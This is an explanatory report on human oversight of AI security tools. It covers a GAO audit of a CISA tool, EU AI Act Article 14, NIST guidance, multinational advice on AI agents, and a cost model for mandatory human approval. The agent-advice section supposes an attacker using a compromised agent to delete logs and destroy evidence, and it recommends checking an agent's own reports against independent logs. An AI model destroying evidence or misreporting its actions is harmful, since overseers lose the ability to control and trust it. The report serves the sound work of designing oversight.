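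GAO compared CISA's management of the tool with 11 practices from its own framework for AI.

| GAO's rating | Practices |
|---|---|
| Fully implemented | Consulting those affected, technical specifications, compliance with laws, human supervision |
| Mostly implemented | Clear goals, documentation of the tool's components |
| Partially implemented | Clear roles, a plan for monitoring |
| Minimally implemented | Documentation of how the whole system performs |
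| Not implemented | Records of data sources, checks that the data were reliable |

CISA could not show what data its developers had used to build the tool. Officials thought the data might have included invented names, email addresses and Social Security numbers, but the people involved had left, and CISA keeps such records for only three years. CISA tested the tool's performance only after putting the 2018 version into use. Its monitoring plan covered the sharing service as a whole but had no procedures for this tool. CISA also had no measure of whether the tool met its goal of sharing threat information quickly.

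CISA earned the top rating for human supervision by considering how much human involvement the tool needed and writing procedures for the reviewers. The auditors worked from documents and interviews, so their rating is evidence that CISA had a review process, but not that the reviewers caught the tool's mistakes.

GAO's recommendations are not binding, but DHS accepted all eight, and GAO now lists them all as implemented, the last in January 2025. CISA tracks the number of detections, the rate of false detections and the time until it shares a report. It also regularly tests the tool on samples of names and numbers in various formats, which can reveal data the tool misses, just as a planted test event can reveal a broken alert path.

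The remedy for the missing data records looks weaker. CISA's new document describes how the tool now receives reports from outside partners, but it cannot replace the lost records of the data used to build the tool. CISA's new test procedures also list the tool's reliance on human review as a limitation.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, and its main duties concern systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider of such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits and interpret its output correctly. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, they must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, disregard, override or reverse the output, and halt the system safely with a "stop" button or similar. A separate article requires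 organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision. A system that acts by itself could comply if somebody can watch it and intervene, an arrangement called "human on the loop". The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as finding a wanted person's face in a crowd. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This rule reduces wrongful action but also raises the chance of rejecting a correct match, just as requiring two SOC analysts to agree raises the chance of dismissing a real threat.

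Some of these duties are much easier to check than others. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but can't directly observe whether an overseer is aware of automation bias. Training people about the bias may not be enough. In the phishing trial, 46% of analysts missed an attack that the agent had labeled harmless, even though they knew roughly how often it was wrong. A better test of compliance would be to plant errors in the system's output and count how many the overseers catch.

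### Does the Act cover security tools?

Article 14 applies to a security tool only if the tool counts as high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including AI that serves as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An intrusion detector at a power company might seem to fit.

However, Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. It describes safety components as systems that directly protect physical infrastructure or people's health and safety, such as water-pressure monitors. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles. EDR software or a phishing agent at the power company therefore probably falls outside Article 14, even though its failure could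 help an attacker cut off the electricity.

The exception in Recital 55 may not cover a program that looks for intruders and also closes a valve when the pressure seems dangerous, because the program is not used "solely" for cybersecurity. Another entry in Annex III covers AI that employers use to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour. A tool that flags unusual downloads could fall under that entry if the employer also uses its scores to judge staff. Recital 55 would not settle that case, because its exception concerns safety components.

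Courts have not been able to decide such questions because the duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, the new date is 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, SOCs can still use Article 14 as a list of design requirements.

### NIST's guidance on alerts and AI

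The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes security guidance that organisations in many countries use. In April 2025, it completed the third revision of its incident-response guide, SP 800-61, titled *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). The guide is advisory and follows the structure of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security goals.

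The framework's goals include triaging and validating incident reports, and declaring an incident when events meet criteria that the organisation has defined. In *Updated NIST Incident Response Guidance SP 800-61 Rev. 3*, the software vendor Tandem compares the new guide with the previous edition. It reports that the criteria should balance risk against false positives, and that the emphasis has moved from searching logs by hand to using SIEMs and automation to reduce noise. An organisation could base its criteria on the costs of missed attacks and unnecessary investigations, as in the earlier escalation formula.

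As worded, neither goal specifies whether a person or a program should do the validating, so a SOC that lets an agent close alerts could claim to meet both. It would still need evidence that the agent's decisions are good enough.

NIST is also preparing guidance on AI and cybersecurity, the Cyber AI Profile. It covers attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI used for defence, and NIST treats all three as sources of risk. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) published a preliminary draft in December 2025, open for public comment until 30 January 2026. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026 before completing the profile.

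NIST had not published a final version by mid-November 2026. *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's web page, still listed the status as "Reviewing Comments" after three working sessions in April and May. The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of AI, but the draft keeps its old title. Organisations can use the draft for ideas, but the final advice may differ.

### Advice on industrial systems

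CISA and agencies from six other countries have published more specific advice for operators of industrial control systems, which run equipment in places such as water-treatment plants and power stations. Their guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), mostly concerns AI that helps run or maintain the equipment, but it also covers AI that detects threats.

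The agencies want operators to know how often a system produces false positives and false negatives, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of real events, which is the comparison the precision formula uses. The agencies also warn that false alarms can distract operators, cause further human error and stop a plant unnecessarily.

Such advice leaves much to the operator. In their fictional example, a system that predicts generator failures has to reduce downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%, but its false alarms only have to be "rare", and the example sets no number for missed failures. A real operator would need numbers for both kinds of error to decide whether the system was good enough.

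The agencies recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Because problems can escalate before operators notice them, the agencies suggest fixed safety limits at which a person has to step in. If a system's performance falls too low, control should return to ordinary automation or to people.

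The agencies also advise training operators to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as a separate vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. This makes human review more independent of the AI. Operators need regular practice to do this well, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode their manual skills.

CISA and its partners state that their guidance imposes no requirements and does not override existing law. Several security vendors, including Darktrace and Palo Alto Networks, contributed to it. They brought technical knowledge, but they also have an interest in what the agencies recommend.

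### Advice on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published advice on AI agents in general. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends considering other solutions first, including removing repetitive work that has little value. For a SOC, that could mean rewriting a noisy rule instead of buying an agent to read its alerts.

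According to TechInformed, a trade publication, the agencies want a person to approve actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. If an agent asks to delete logs, the request should wait until a person has reviewed it, because an attacker who controls the agent could use it to destroy evidence. The agencies also recommend several independent monitoring systems, so that staff can compare an agent's own report with the system's logs.

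In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate gave similar advice on using agents for cyber defence. It recommends starting with clearly defined, lower-risk uses, giving agents only the permissions they need, and keeping human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. This resembles the staged approach described earlier.

An organisation still has to decide which actions count as high-impact. Isolating one laptop from the network for an hour probably doesn't, unless a surgeon is using it during an operation.

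### The argument over mandatory approval

A legislator could make this advice a legal duty by requiring human approval before any AI security tool acts. The main benefit would be protection against wrongful action, since an approver may know that a suspicious login belongs to an administrator on a business trip, or notice that an attacker has planted false evidence in a log. CISA and its partners add that taking part in decisions keeps operators in practice for emergencies. Naming an approver also makes it clearer who is responsible for a mistake.

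Human review takes time, and attackers are getting faster. In a May 2026 paper, the Australian Signals Directorate reports that attackers increasingly use AI to develop attacks faster and launch them at scale. A tool that has to wait overnight for a person could be much less useful against them.

Approval can also become a formality. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes an expert who complains that too many people see human oversight as a "panacea". An organisation may then worry less about the tool's accuracy because somebody signs off on its actions.

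The earlier comparison between acting at once and waiting assumed that the approver always makes the right decision. A small change allows for a careless one. As before, *q* is the probability that the threat is real, *L* the harm done during the wait and *D* the cost of disruption. Let *r* be the share of wrongful actions that the approver refuses. Ignoring the approver's wages and any refusals of correct actions, approval is worthwhile when

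(1 − *q*) × *r* × *D* > *q* × *L*.

When a tool is right 80% of the time, waiting for an approver who refuses 90% of wrongful actions is worthwhile if *L* is less than 22.5% of *D*. If the approver refuses only 10% of them, *L* must be less than 2.5% of *D*. If harm grows steadily during the wait, the more careful approver can therefore take nine times as long as the other before approval does more harm than good. An approver who accepts everything stops no wrongful actions, so any harmful delay makes approval worse than acting at once.

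A legal duty to obtain approval imposes the delay but does not guarantee a high *r*, the chance that the approver refuses a wrongful action. A better rule would also require organisations to measure *r*. They could occasionally insert a request for a wrongful action, block the tool from carrying it out, and record whether the approver refuses. If an approver accepted 20 out of 20 such requests, *r* would be below about 14% with 95% confidence, using the exact form of the rule of three.

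The case for mandatory approval is best for actions that are rare, damaging and hard to reverse, and weakest for frequent, minor ones.

A duty limited to high-impact actions may not cover one of the most dangerous things an agent can do, closing the alert for a real attack, because closing an alert changes nothing on the network and is easy to reverse. Requiring approval for every closure would bring back the workload that made CISA stop reviewing every submission. A duty to audit a sample of closed alerts, as suggested earlier for the phishing agent, would take much less time.
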